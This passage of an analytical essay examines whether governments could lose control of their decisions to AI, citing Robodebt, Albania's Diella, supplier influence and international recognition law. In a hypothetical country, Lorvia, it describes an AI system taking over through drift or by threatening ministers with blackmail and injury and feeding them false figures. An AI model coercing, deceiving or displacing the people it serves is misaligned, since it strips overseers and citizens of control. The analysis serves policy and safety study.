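One of Niu's modern examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments. An automated system compared the income people had reported with their tax records. It spread a year's earnings evenly across the fortnights, so someone with irregular work could appear to have been overpaid. The agency then demanded the money, and the recipient had to prove the debt was wrong. Niu argues that because the debts were so difficult to contest, the system shielded the Cabinet from the harm it was causing, until the scale of the injustice forced a royal commission.

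The public record supports only part of this. Newspapers, recipients and the national ombudsman were criticising the scheme by early 2017, but the government kept using the averaging method until late 2019, when it was losing a court case. The royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful. The proposal that reached the Cabinet still stated that no change in the law was needed.

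People had kept that information from ministers. The software did simple arithmetic that the government had chosen and could stop, so the government had not lost control to a machine. Robodebt shows how automation can put the burden of correcting mistakes on the people least able to carry it, and how officials can filter what ministers learn.

### Ten democracies and their recorded AI failures

Niu also looked for statistical evidence of the mechanism in ten advanced industrial democracies between 2016 and 2024. If digital administrations absorb failures before the public hears of them, fewer AI failures should become public as a country's administration goes digital.

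The data on failures come from the AI Incident Database, which collects cases from news reports and other public sources. Niu measured digital administration with the online services score from a United Nations index of electronic government. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many public services are online and how sophisticated they are. In a separate comparison, Niu used the index's score for education and skills to predict the share of workers on LinkedIn with AI skills. The models compare each country with itself over time and use the previous year's scores.

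| What Niu tried to predict | Predictor | Estimate (standard error) | Country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers with AI skills (logged) | Education and skills | 0.492 (0.261) | 80 |
| Whether the database records any incident | Online services | −1.004 (0.498) | 80 |
| The same, by a different method (log-odds) | Online services | −6.337 (3.190) | 48 |
| Incidents per million people (logged) | Online services | −0.018 (0.124) | 80 |

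In the second estimate, a 0.1 rise in the online services score is associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database records any incident for that country the following year. The alternative method implies that the same rise nearly halves the odds. Online services had no clear relation to the rate of incidents. Niu takes these results to mean that digital administration affects whether failures become public, but not how large they are once they do.

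The evidence for this is thin. The sample has only ten countries, and the alternative method could use only six of them, because the other four had incidents in every year or in none. The alternative method's result only just reaches the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and the main estimate misses it. The United Nations publishes its index every two years, so the 80 country-years contain less information than 80 independent observations would. Niu describes the incident rate as covering only years in which the database recorded an incident. But that estimate uses the same number of country-years as the one for whether any incident occurred, which must include years without incidents. This casts doubt on the contrast Niu draws between the two.

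The online services score also measures government websites and forms, not AI, and the database includes failures by private companies. Niu acknowledges that the figures cannot show whether an administration has fewer failures or only reports fewer.

Even a complete list of AI failures would be a poor guide to who holds power, because it would leave out a system that effectively set a country's budget and did so competently, but might include dozens of entries for a faulty chatbot with no authority. Better evidence would be how often officials reject or rewrite an AI system's drafts, whether their version then takes effect, and whether the office could still work with the system switched off.

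Some of Niu's proposed safeguards would produce this kind of evidence. Agencies would keep records of documents that a system found but left out, and officials would have to give reasons before approving a high-stakes draft. Another safeguard would attach a written counter-argument to each recommendation and record how the official settled the disagreement.

### Dependence, influence and control

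Both papers use "control" and "power" without specifying exactly what a government would have to lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, do not count.

They list four requirements:

1. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them.
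2. They need a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting.
3. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
4. The people and systems working for them must pursue goals that fit with their own.

A government that loses any of these loses some control, but an AI system does not necessarily gain it. Chin and colleagues mention courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence. Such a court might become unable to judge cases properly even though no AI system had taken over judging.

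Whether someone is in control also depends on which level of decision is considered. The managers of a delivery company do not steer its lorries, but they control the business if the parcels reliably arrive. Similarly, a minister can let software choose which restaurants to inspect and still control food safety policy, as long as the minister can change the policy and the inspections change with it.

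These definitions help to distinguish control from dependence and influence. A government depends on AI if it could not carry out its decisions without AI, as it already depends on electricity. AI influences a government if its advice changes what ministers decide. An AI system has control only if it sets the goals and reliably achieves them. A government may be heavily dependent on AI and strongly influenced by it, but it is not a nominal government if it can still decide otherwise and carry out its decision.

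Dependence on AI can still turn into loss of control if people lose the skills they would need to make the decisions themselves again. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which people did fraction and reading exercises, some with an AI assistant. When the researchers removed the assistant without warning, the people who had used it gave up more often and solved 57 per cent of the fraction problems in a test, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had it.

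The payments company Klarna had a similar problem on a larger scale. It reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, but had to start hiring people again when service quality fell. Klarna could do this because it could still find people who knew the work. Running a finance ministry is very different from doing fractions or customer service, but a ministry that had trained no new experts for fifteen years would probably find it harder to recover.

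### Control by an AI and control through it

If an AI system drafts a government's decisions, the drafts may reflect the wishes of someone who directs the system. One candidate is the company that supplies it. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe five ways in which a supplier can shape a state's military decisions without any formal authority:

- It can build restrictions into the model or its terms of service.
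- It can change how the model behaves through an update.
- It can withdraw access, or threaten to.
- It can keep information to itself that the state would need to work out why the model refused a request or gave a particular answer.
- Its customers can slowly adjust their own expectations to what the product will do.

A company with no bad intentions may change the advice a general receives when it updates its product for all its customers. Wei and Shu therefore think that keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough, since the supplier's policies may already have narrowed the options that person is choosing from.

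Officials can also govern through an AI system. Whoever writes its instructions and chooses which documents it may search has much the same opportunity to influence decisions as the Tang eunuchs had. A president's staff could use the system to steer the president, but a president could also gain control by using it to bypass an unwilling civil service.

One can tell these cases apart by who could change the AI system's goals. If the supplier can, and the government's decisions change as a result, the supplier has control. If a small group of officials can, they have control, much as a palace faction would, but with better tools. The AI system itself would have control only if it pursued goals of its own that none of these people could change. Chin and colleagues allow for this possibility and do not think an AI system would need to be conscious to have goals in this sense.

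A government can replace a supplier or dismiss officials who direct an AI system, but neither step would help much against a system that nobody directs. All of these arrangements would look alike from outside, because a human minister would be signing the documents.

Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that the actions of autonomous AI systems fall outside the law altogether. Courts judge whether a person has acted legally or illegally, but an autonomous AI system is not a legal person and has no intentions that a court could recognise. States that build such systems into their basic functions would then be unable to hold the systems to account, and this would affect authoritarian states as much as democracies.

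This underrates a simple remedy that courts already use, which is to hold organisations responsible for the systems they deploy. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a passenger a discount, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. The remedy works as long as the organisation can change what its system does. If it could not, Veitch's worry would be much more serious.

### What governments had delegated by late 2026

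In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system that had been an assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister who would make public contracts free of corruption. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant provisions, arguing that the government had created a ministerial post with no basis in the constitution.

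Albania's Constitutional Court rejected, by a majority, the opposition's request to overturn the appointment of the "virtual minister" Diella on 8 October 2026. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), the court held that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reported that the judges treated Diella as a technological tool whose use leaves the rules on responsibility and accountability unchanged.

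The opposition lost largely because the court found that the provisions had no independent legal effect for it to review, and that there was no actual office-holder whose appointment it could examine. The court published its full reasons on 9 November. 24 Orë's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* ("It is not an official but an AI platform", 2026) put the conclusion in its headline. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) likewise stressed that the decrees had not created a new ministry.

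Diella therefore has no legal authority of its own to award a contract. It can assist officials, but a human must hold the power and answer for how it is used. Before the ruling, Chin and colleagues mentioned Diella as a case of AI taking over decisions "at least on paper", but that description no longer applies.

In practice, an official who accepts every recommendation Diella makes has handed over the decision in Niu's sense, regardless of the constitution. The people who run the system matter too. In December 2025, Albanian prosecutors accused senior managers of the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders, and a court placed them under house arrest.

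In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. The White House budget office listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in US federal agencies for 2024, and agencies classed a few hundred of them as affecting people's rights or safety. The office's April 2025 rules require human oversight where AI is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people.

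Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence and support planning. The American programme Project Maven began by analysing images and other sensor data. Wei and Shu note that NATO has since acquired a system developed from it. Individual commanders also use ordinary commercial products. Chin and colleagues report that Major General William Taylor, who commanded American troops in South Korea, said in 2025 that he consulted ChatGPT to help him "make decisions at the right time".

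In all these cases, people still formally make the final decision. Inventories and rules describe which tools an agency has and how its staff should use them, but they seldom show how often officials overrule the software, so it is largely unknown how much its advice affects decisions in practice.

### Reasons to expect governments to stay in control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument against expecting AI to take over from human institutions. They think AI will transform society roughly as electricity did, and that control will stay mainly with people and organisations. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of supervising machines as the machines do more of the work.

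Their forecast rests on the difference between what AI can do and what people use it for. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their later essay defending this view, lists some of the steps between the two. Someone has to build a product around the new capability, organisations have to change how they work, and everyone has to deal with regulation. In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicted that the transformation would take decades and that "everything will change yet mostly stay the same".

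They also think that people can control AI systems without giving them perfect motives. Organisations already use audits, monitoring and limits on access to manage powerful machines and unreliable employees, and they can do the same with AI. A company whose systems keep failing will lose customers or face lawsuits, so it has good reason to invest in supervision.

AI has become much more capable since the essay appeared, but this does not refute its forecast about how quickly institutions will change. Slow adoption would give governments time to notice problems and correct them. But gradual disempowerment is also slow, so slow adoption does not rule it out. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, similarly argues that gradual early effects do not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

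In a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they did not mean "normal" to suggest that adapting to AI would be easy. Their main recommendation is resilience, the ability to adapt as unforeseen effects appear. They concede that they should have made clearer that resilience is needed against diffuse risks as well as catastrophes. Gradual loss of control is a diffuse risk.

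The two sides disagree most about competition. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations that supervise their AI badly to lose out to competitors, while Kulveit and colleagues expect those that supervise it closely to lose out, because human review is slow. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how quickly mistakes become visible. A driverless car that crashes harms its maker's reputation the same day, but the effects of a bad industrial policy may take ten years to appear, and by then people will disagree about the cause. Competition will therefore probably protect human control better in transport than in the decisions that matter most to a cabinet.

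A government can also design its systems so it never relies on one supplier. In Wei and Shu's proposal, commercial models only provide analysis. State-owned software chooses which model to use, applies the state's rules and keeps a record, and an authorised person approves any serious action. Their suggested test is whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy or withdrew. A government can also run a model on its own computers, so the supplier cannot switch it off.

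Wei and Shu propose a design but don't test it in an experiment, and replacing one model with another has limits. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supplied 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections. A ministry could change supplier and receive much the same advice. Switching protects it from a particular company, but it would still depend on AI and need people who could tell when the advice was wrong.

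The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that states sometimes resist a supplier's influence. In July 2025 the company announced an agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, to develop AI for national security. They later disagreed over Anthropic's limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and in 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

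The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The government's motives are therefore in dispute, but it was willing to cut off a supplier whose models it had been using, and a government that had lost control could hardly have done that.

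The case is weaker evidence about less visible kinds of influence. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, so officials knew what they were objecting to. They would find it harder to object to how a model selects documents or how it words a draft. If the Pentagon gives the same work to another company's models, it will be free of Anthropic's restrictions but will rely on AI as much as before.

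## Whether other states would go on recognising a government controlled by AI

No known government has lost control of its decisions to an AI system, and hardly anyone has written about how other states would respond if one did. Lawyers have paid more attention to states that use AI. Any answer therefore has to be based on rules and practices that developed for human rulers.

### AI as a kind of rebel

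The closest work is by two Iranian lawyers, Mahmoudi and Moradinasab (2024). In *تحليل العلاقة بين الذكاء الاصطناعي والدول الفاشلة* ("Analysis of the relation between artificial intelligence and failed states"), they argue that AI could push states into failure much as rebel groups do. They define a failed state as one that can no longer provide public goods or meet its obligations to its citizens and other states. Rebels often cause this by taking control away from the government. AI systems act with some independence and can escape a state's control, so they might end up controlling a territory, as the Taliban did in Afghanistan. The state would gradually lose its real authority but keep its legal authority.

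They think AI would be more dangerous than rebels because it would affect every state, however democratic. They compare this to the Covid-19 pandemic, when in their view every state counted as a failed state because none could control the disease.

The comparison with rebels fails on the question of recognition. Other states usually reconsider whom they recognise when a second claimant appears, and rebels can be that claimant because they hold towns, have commanders and often want to be the government. Mahmoudi and Moradinasab themselves note that AI does not claim statehood. A system that drafts a cabinet's decisions holds no towns and sends no rival delegation to the United Nations, so foreign ministries would have nothing to react to.

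A state would still exist if it failed, as Somalia did. Mahmoudi and Moradinasab accept that under existing law states disappear only in special circumstances such as merger, break-up or annexation. Their warning that AI could abolish the present system of states therefore depends on AI changing the law, and they say little about how that would happen. Their Covid-19 example weakens the warning, because if every state failed in 2020, no government lost recognition as a result.

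Several of the examples also concern governments that still controlled their software. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch state from using an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. The algorithm may have harmed people, but judges could still order officials to switch it off.

A government controlled by AI would differ from Somalia's in a more basic way, because someone or something other than the government would control the country, whereas nobody controlled Somalia. The state would still collect taxes, the police would follow orders and foreign border guards would accept the country's passports. Outsiders noticed Somalia's collapse because so much stopped working, but this country might even look better governed than before, paying its debts on time and sending well-prepared diplomats to every meeting.

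A country whose government was controlled by AI would not be a failed state by Mahmoudi and Moradinasab's definition. Jackson's term "quasi-state" also fits poorly, because the state would have plenty of capacity to govern and only its ministers would lack it. "Nominal government" is a better description.

### One country in four versions

Suppose a democracy called Lorvia has an elected cabinet, a capital, an army and a seat at the United Nations. Its ministries use one AI system to prepare laws, budgets and instructions to officials. The system's choices now prevail, and ministers could not get a different decision carried out. Other states' response would depend largely on how the system gained control and who says that it has. The conclusions about Lorvia are inferred from cases about human rulers, and nobody has tested them.

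Control of a government could pass gradually to an AI system if ministers got used to approving whatever it drafted, and the officials who could have written an alternative retired without being replaced. No one would have threatened anyone, and most ministers would say that they were in charge.

Lorvia's government passes every test that other states normally apply. The cabinet sits in the capital, the foreign minister signs the list of delegates, and no rival sends another list. Of the factors in the Somali rice case, the government has a constitutional title and normal dealings with Britain. It is less clear whether it exercises control "of itself", but a judge would have no reason to examine this unless someone in the case raised it, and the law presumes that the government is autonomous. Lorvia's ministers would not have to do anything to remain the government. Pavlopoulos writes that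 people in office can keep their claim to be the government by not resigning, even if they do not regularly exercise any function.

**Coercion.** The system controls the payments network and holds copies of ministers' private messages. It threatens to ruin or injure any minister who disobeys, and the ministers comply without telling anyone. As long as they keep quiet, Lorvia looks the same from abroad as it does under drift, and the tests give the same results.

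If the threats became public, other states would probably go on recognising the ministers but start to doubt their signatures. Venezuela in 2026 is the closest real comparison. After American forces captured Maduro, President Trump said that his own staff would "run" the country. According to Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, he also described Delcy Rodríguez as "essentially willing to do what we think is necessary". Caracas Chronicles' *How the World has Reacted to Delcy Rodríguez’s Rule* (2026) reports that some governments questioned her legitimacy or repeated their support for the opposition's victory in the 2024 election, while old allies and pragmatic neighbours dealt with her government or recognised it. The IMF had accepted her government by April.

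An American president's announcement that outsiders were in charge did not prevent recognition of Rodríguez's government. The parallel is imperfect because the United States could use its international standing to get her accepted, and an AI system would have no such standing. Her government could also still bargain, which Lorvia's ministers cannot.

The AI system might instead force the prime minister to resign so that a more obedient deputy could take over under the constitution. Pavlopoulos finds it unclear whether international law treats a resignation under duress as valid. In cases where duress is arguable, such as the resignations of Aristide in Haiti in 2004 and Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe in 2017, the government that resigned never tried to reclaim its position. Other states would most likely accept the deputy.

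Suppose a prime minister and foreign minister flee to a neighbouring country and announce that an AI system has taken over. If no person at home claims to be the government, the ministers have a strong case for continued recognition, because they are the incumbents and can still sign credentials.

The exiles' position is much weaker if the ministers who stayed behind choose a new prime minister and say the exiles invented the story to escape a corruption inquiry. The capital-city test then favours those who stayed. The UN Credentials Committee would probably postpone a decision, which leaves the existing delegation in place, so much would depend on which side Lorvia's ambassador took.

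Lawyers would disagree as well. Talmon's criteria would help the exiles only if the takeover breached international law, and it may not if no state directs the system. Pavlopoulos's rules favour whichever side has the better claim under Lorvia's constitution. The exiles would probably keep their title at first, but they would need evidence of the takeover, such as system records or an engineer willing to testify. Without it, foreign governments could easily mistake the takeover for an ordinary political quarrel.

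An AI system that openly declared itself the government of a state would not meet Pavlopoulos's definition of a government, however well it governed. He defines a government as "a person or collectivity of persons" that claims to govern the state. Claimants can issue a declaration or a decree, or simply start doing what a government does. They can even be foreign. In June 1945 the four Allied powers claimed supreme authority over Germany, and other states accepted their joint council as its government. But every successful claimant so far has consisted of people.

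An AI system claiming to be Lorvia's government would also have trouble with credentials, because only certain office-holders can sign them. This is the version in which the claimant best meets the test of control "of itself", since the system does run the country. But it has no constitutional title, and other governments would have strong reasons not to be the first to recognise it. They would probably keep recognising what was left of the last human government, or treat Lorvia as a state without a government. They would still have to talk to the system about flights, borders and their own citizens in Lorvia, as many now talk to the Taliban without recognising them.

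An AI system that controlled a government would have a better chance of getting loans, access to foreign courts and a vote at the United Nations if it kept a human prime minister in office.

| Version | Capital-city test | UN credentials | Factors from the Somali rice case | Autonomy | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Passes | Valid signature and no rival | Constitutional title and normal dealings; control "of itself" is doubtful, but nobody asks | Presumed | Recognition continues, perhaps indefinitely |
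| Coercion | Passes | Valid signature and no rival | The same while it stays secret; serious doubt about control once exposed | Presumed; unclear after exposure | Recognition continues, with doubts about signatures after exposure |
| Exile | Favours any ministers who stayed | Probably postponed if there are two lists | Exiles may have the title but have lost control | Exiles pass; those at home are open to challenge | Exiles keep recognition at first, for longer if they have proof |
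| Open claim | The system holds the capital, but the test has only ever covered people | No valid signature | Strong control, no constitutional title, only informal dealings | Does not arise, because the claimant is not a person | Recognition refused, practical contacts continue |

### Why recognition would probably continue

States seldom stop recognising a government unless there is an acceptable replacement, and Lorvia would have none if AI gained control through drift or secret coercion. A foreign embassy would still need the same officials to issue permits and protect its country's citizens.

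An AI-controlled government might be very good to deal with, and other states have little reason to ask who controls a government that answers letters promptly and repays its loans. Venezuela shows how far usefulness can outweigh principle. The United States had recognised the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, as the winner of the 2024 election. *Venezuela Beyond the Use of Force and Maduro's Immunity* (Jarast, 2026) points out that when the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, called for González to be recognised after Maduro's capture, Trump dismissed the idea and chose Rodríguez, a longtime minister under Maduro. The two countries restored diplomatic relations on 5 March 2026, according to *Aftermath of US intervention*, a report from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA).

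Other states would find it hard to prove that an AI controlled Lorvia's government. An intelligence service might learn that the ministers never overrule the system, but publishing the evidence could expose its sources. The ministers could reply that they follow the system's advice because it is good. A foreign government would then have to show that they were unable to reject it, despite a legal presumption in the ministers' favour.

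Other governments would also have a reason not to challenge Lorvia's cabinet. If Lorvia's ministries came to depend on AI, other countries' ministries probably would too, perhaps on a system from the same supplier, so a challenge would invite questions about how the challenger's own cabinet made decisions. African governments respected each other's borders for a similar reason, since disputing a neighbour's borders would have invited disputes over their own.

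### Why it might not

Fear is the most obvious reason recognition might end. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how foreign governments might react if they thought powerful AI would let the United States threaten their survival. Some might consider preventive war, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest do not think it is at all clear that AI could give any country such an advantage, but they point out that the fear could be dangerous even if mistaken. A neighbour that believed an AI system commanded Lorvia's army might be just as alarmed.

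But frightened governments could take more direct action than withdrawing recognition, such as cutting Lorvia off from their networks, imposing sanctions or attacking its data centres. Some states already claim a right to use force against an armed group in another country, without that country's consent, if its government is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, describes this doctrine as controversial and considers it in connection with AI. The United States relied on it in 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria, whose government kept its seat at the United Nations. Other states could likewise go on recognising Lorvia's government while attacking the data centres that run the AI controlling it.

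Leaks would matter more if the AI coerced ministers than if control drifted to it as they came to rely on its drafts. A threatened minister could reveal the threats, as could an engineer who found them. Under drift, there would be no secret to reveal. A retired official could say that ministers always accept the AI's drafts, but officials in other countries might say the same of their own ministers.

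Broken promises could also reveal that a government has lost control. If its foreign minister repeatedly made commitments that were not carried out, such as agreeing at a summit to open a port that then stayed closed, other governments would conclude that the minister could not deliver. But governments quite often reach that conclusion about weak ministers, and they usually respond by finding out who can deliver and dealing with them as well, rather than by withdrawing recognition.

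The greatest danger to Lorvia's government would come from its human opponents. An opposition leader could promise to switch the system off, and a hostile neighbour could support that leader. Other states would then have a reason to stop recognising the cabinet and someone to recognise instead. Opponents would be tempted to accuse a government of being controlled by AI even if it were not, because almost any government that used AI would find the charge hard to disprove. After a few false accusations, foreign ministries might ignore later ones that were true.

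A government that had gradually come under AI control could probably keep its recognition for many years. Exposure of coercion would threaten that recognition more, mainly if it led ministers or opposition leaders to come forward as an alternative government.

### Treaties signed under threat

If other states went on recognising Lorvia's ministers, they would also go on accepting those ministers' signatures on treaties. The main rules on treaties are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). Under Article 7, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister represents the state because of the office they hold, and needs no other proof of authority. Other states do not have to ask who drafted the treaty or decided that the minister should sign it. A treaty signed under drift would therefore bind Lorvia. If the AI system itself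 purported to sign, the act would have no legal effect under Article 8 unless Lorvia later confirmed it.

Coercion is different because, under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by acts or threats against its representative. The commentary *Coercion of a Representative of a State* gives several examples. In 1905 Japanese envoys surrounded the room where Korea's emperor and ministers were meeting until they accepted a Japanese protectorate. In 1939 Hitler and his ministers threatened Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, until he signed away Bohemia and Moravia.

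The examples concern threats by foreign rulers and states, but Article 51 does not specify who must make the threat. Under the neighbouring articles, by contrast, a state can escape a treaty because of fraud or the bribery of its representative only if "another negotiating State" was responsible, directly or, for bribery, indirectly. The usual reason for Article 51 also applies whatever the source of the threat. A state can consent only through people, so a signature obtained by terrifying its representative does not express the state's consent. If an AI system threatened to injure Lorvia's foreign minister to obtain a signature, the resulting treaty would therefore probably be void.

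Much depends on whether the threat is against the minister or the state. If the system threatened to cut off the country's electricity, it would be coercing Lorvia as a whole. Article 52 covers coercion of a state, but only by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter, which were written to govern relations between states. Hácha faced both kinds of threat, because Hitler also threatened to bomb Prague.

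Deception would be even harder to challenge. If the system gave the minister false figures, Lorvia could not invoke fraud under Article 49 unless another party to the negotiations was responsible for the deception. It could plead error under Article 48, but not if its own conduct had contributed to the error, and its choice to rely on the system might count as such conduct.

Lorvia could also find it hard in practice to have a treaty set aside. A state must normally notify the other parties and give its reasons, and Lorvia's notice would have to come from the government that the system was threatening. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 826th meeting* (1966), from the drafting of the convention, a speaker distinguished coercion from fraud because coercion was "an open, outright threat". Lorvia's ministers would know of the threat, but other states might hear of it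 only after the ministers escaped or regained control.

Lorvia would not necessarily lose its case because of the delay. A state that learns of an error or fraud and carries on with the treaty can lose the right to object, but Article 45 does not apply this rule to coercion. Under Article 69, if a treaty partner had not known of the threats, what it did in good faith before Lorvia complained would not be unlawful merely because the treaty was void.

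Articles 51 and 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which void treaties obtained by coercion, would not undo ordinary cooperation. They apply only to treaties, so they do not decide whether Rodríguez validly reopened an embassy or appointed a minister. An opinion article in Common Dreams went further, arguing that all of her cooperation with the United States was void because the Americans had coerced it.

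### Who answers for what the system does

Lorvia would also be responsible for the harm the system did through the state's institutions. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, anything a state organ does counts as an act of the state, whether the organ is a ministry, a court or an army unit. If Lorvia's finance ministry unlawfully seized a foreign company on the system's instructions, Lorvia would owe compensation even if no minister had chosen to do it.

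Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, reaches a similar conclusion about cyber operations. A state that deploys an AI system is responsible for consequences it could reasonably have foreseen, even if nobody can explain why the system acted as it did. Marques also relies on Article 7 of the 2001 articles, under which a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. He writes about states that use AI, not states that have lost control to it, but the same rule would make it hard for Lorvia to avoid responsibility by saying that the system had disobeyed.

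Lorvia might invoke Article 23, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. But the excuse fails if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. A government that connected one system to all its ministries after years of public warnings would have a poor case.

If the ministers fled, the officials who stayed would still be organs of the state, and Article 4 would still apply. Article 9 covers the rarer case in which people carry out government functions because the official authorities are absent and circumstances call for someone to do so. In 1987 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal relied on this rule to hold Iran responsible for the conduct of Revolutionary Guards who had acted as immigration officers at Tehran airport soon after the revolution.

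Article 9 applies to a "person or group of persons". On that wording, it would cover technicians who kept a customs office running in Lorvia, but not an AI system that ran the office alone. A court could avoid this gap by treating the system as equipment belonging to the agency that installed it.

The law of state responsibility would be harder to apply to an AI system that openly replaced the government. Under Article 10, a state is responsible for what rebels did if they later become its government, but an AI system could not become the government on Pavlopoulos's definition. Mahmoudi and Moradinasab think that for now there is always a state, a company or a person behind an AI system. They predict that the law will eventually have to hold AI itself responsible, as the UN Security Council did with a Congolese rebel group in 2002. Outsiders can arrest a rebel group's leaders and seize its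 money, but it is unclear what punishing an AI system would involve or who would benefit.

In most versions of the scenario, Lorvia's taxpayers would therefore have to pay for decisions that none of their representatives had made. Mobutu's debts left Zaire's people in much the same position. Foreign creditors would at least have a solvent state to claim from, which gives them another reason not to dispute its government's right to represent it.

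### A controller that is not a state

If another state secretly directed the AI system, Lorvia would have a puppet government and the existing rules would apply, but the foreign direction would be hard to prove. Pavlopoulos discusses signs that lawyers have used to identify puppets: a foreign army set the government up, most of the population rejected it, foreigners held its senior posts, or it took foreign direction in important matters. Lorvia would show none of the first three, and Pavlopoulos regards the fourth as what has to be proved rather than as evidence for it.

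The law is less clear if a foreign company directs the system for its own purposes. The autonomy criterion might cover control by a company, but the modern examples all involve control by states. An older example is the English East India Company, which collected the revenue of Bengal from 1765 while a local ruler, the nawab, kept his title. But the company also had an army and, increasingly, the backing of the British state, so lawyers could have counted it as an arm of Britain.

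A domestic company or a system that nobody directs would fall outside the criterion as lawyers now understand it. The rule against intervention in other countries' affairs has a similar limit. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the rule assumes that harmful acts have a purpose and come from a state. The article raises the question of whether the law should still respond when AI has the same effects without a foreign power directing it. Veitch sees a larger problem, which is that states neither created nor authorised the power of autonomous AI and may be left with little role except as its customers. Unlike most customers, Lorvia could not stop buying if its ministries no longer worked without the system.

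There is a good case for extending the autonomy criterion to AI. The criterion exists to protect a state's freedom to act, and Lorvia would lose that freedom whether it took orders from a foreign government or from an AI on its own territory. But extending the criterion could give powerful states a new excuse to deny recognition to governments they dislike.

Extending it would also conflict with a state's freedom to choose its own political system. Pavlopoulos gives this freedom great weight and accepts that a government can exercise control through any institutional arrangement. If Lorvia's parliament lawfully passed an act requiring ministers to follow the system's recommendations, the ministers could say that their country had chosen to be governed this way. This argument would be much stronger if parliament could still repeal the act and have the repeal obeyed. The test should be whether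 the country could take its powers back, as it is for members of the European Union.

### What other governments could check or demand

Diplomats could start by testing whether a minister's instructions have any effect. They might ask Lorvia's trade minister to change a clause during a meeting, without advisers or devices, and then see whether the ministry carried out the change. One success would prove little, because a system could allow small concessions to make ministers appear to be in charge. Several changes on matters where the ministry had firmly argued the other way would be better evidence. Asking ministers to explain their policies without notes is easier but less useful, since a minister can understand a decision without being able to change it.

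The Vienna Convention lets states agree that a treaty will bind them only after ratification, and treaty partners could insist on a recorded vote in parliament first. Secretly threatening two hundred members of parliament is harder than threatening one foreign minister. A vote would protect less against a gradual drift of control to an AI system, because the members might all be relying on that system for advice. A treaty could also let inspectors see how often officials had rejected the system's drafts, or give ministers a private way to signal that they were under threat.

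Lenders have more leverage than most diplomats. The IMF or the World Bank could ask a borrower's finance ministry to prepare part of its budget each year with the AI system switched off. If the ministry couldn't do it, it would find out while there was still time to train more staff.

These demands would be easier to accept if they applied to both sides. A government that asked to inspect Lorvia's records should expect to show its own, which would discourage accusations made only to embarrass a rival. But few governments would open their military systems on any terms, and those systems would worry their neighbours most.

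Another approach is to change the AI systems themselves. Patell and Guest propose that American developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, which set out how developers intend their AI to behave and which they train it to follow. The aim is to reassure America's rivals that the United States would not use powerful AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest think this would have some value even if the text were fairly easy to circumvent.

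Training AI to respect sovereignty would be a much weaker guarantee, because training sometimes fails and users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. Foreign governments would have to be confident that the models they knew about respected sovereignty, that nobody had retrained those models since, and that no secret ones existed. Developers would also need each generation of AI to pass the principle on to the next. Patell and Guest warn that this could mean making a system's goals hard to change, when many researchers think being able to change them is essential for safety.

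The proposal would also need different wording to help Lorvia. A model trained to respect other countries' sovereignty might refuse to help one state dominate another but still take over decisions from the government it worked for. Developers could instruct it to leave those decisions to officials and to tell them when they have stopped checking its work. That might slow the government's gradual loss of control. It would do little against a system that had already begun to threaten ministers, since it would no longer be following its developer's instructions.
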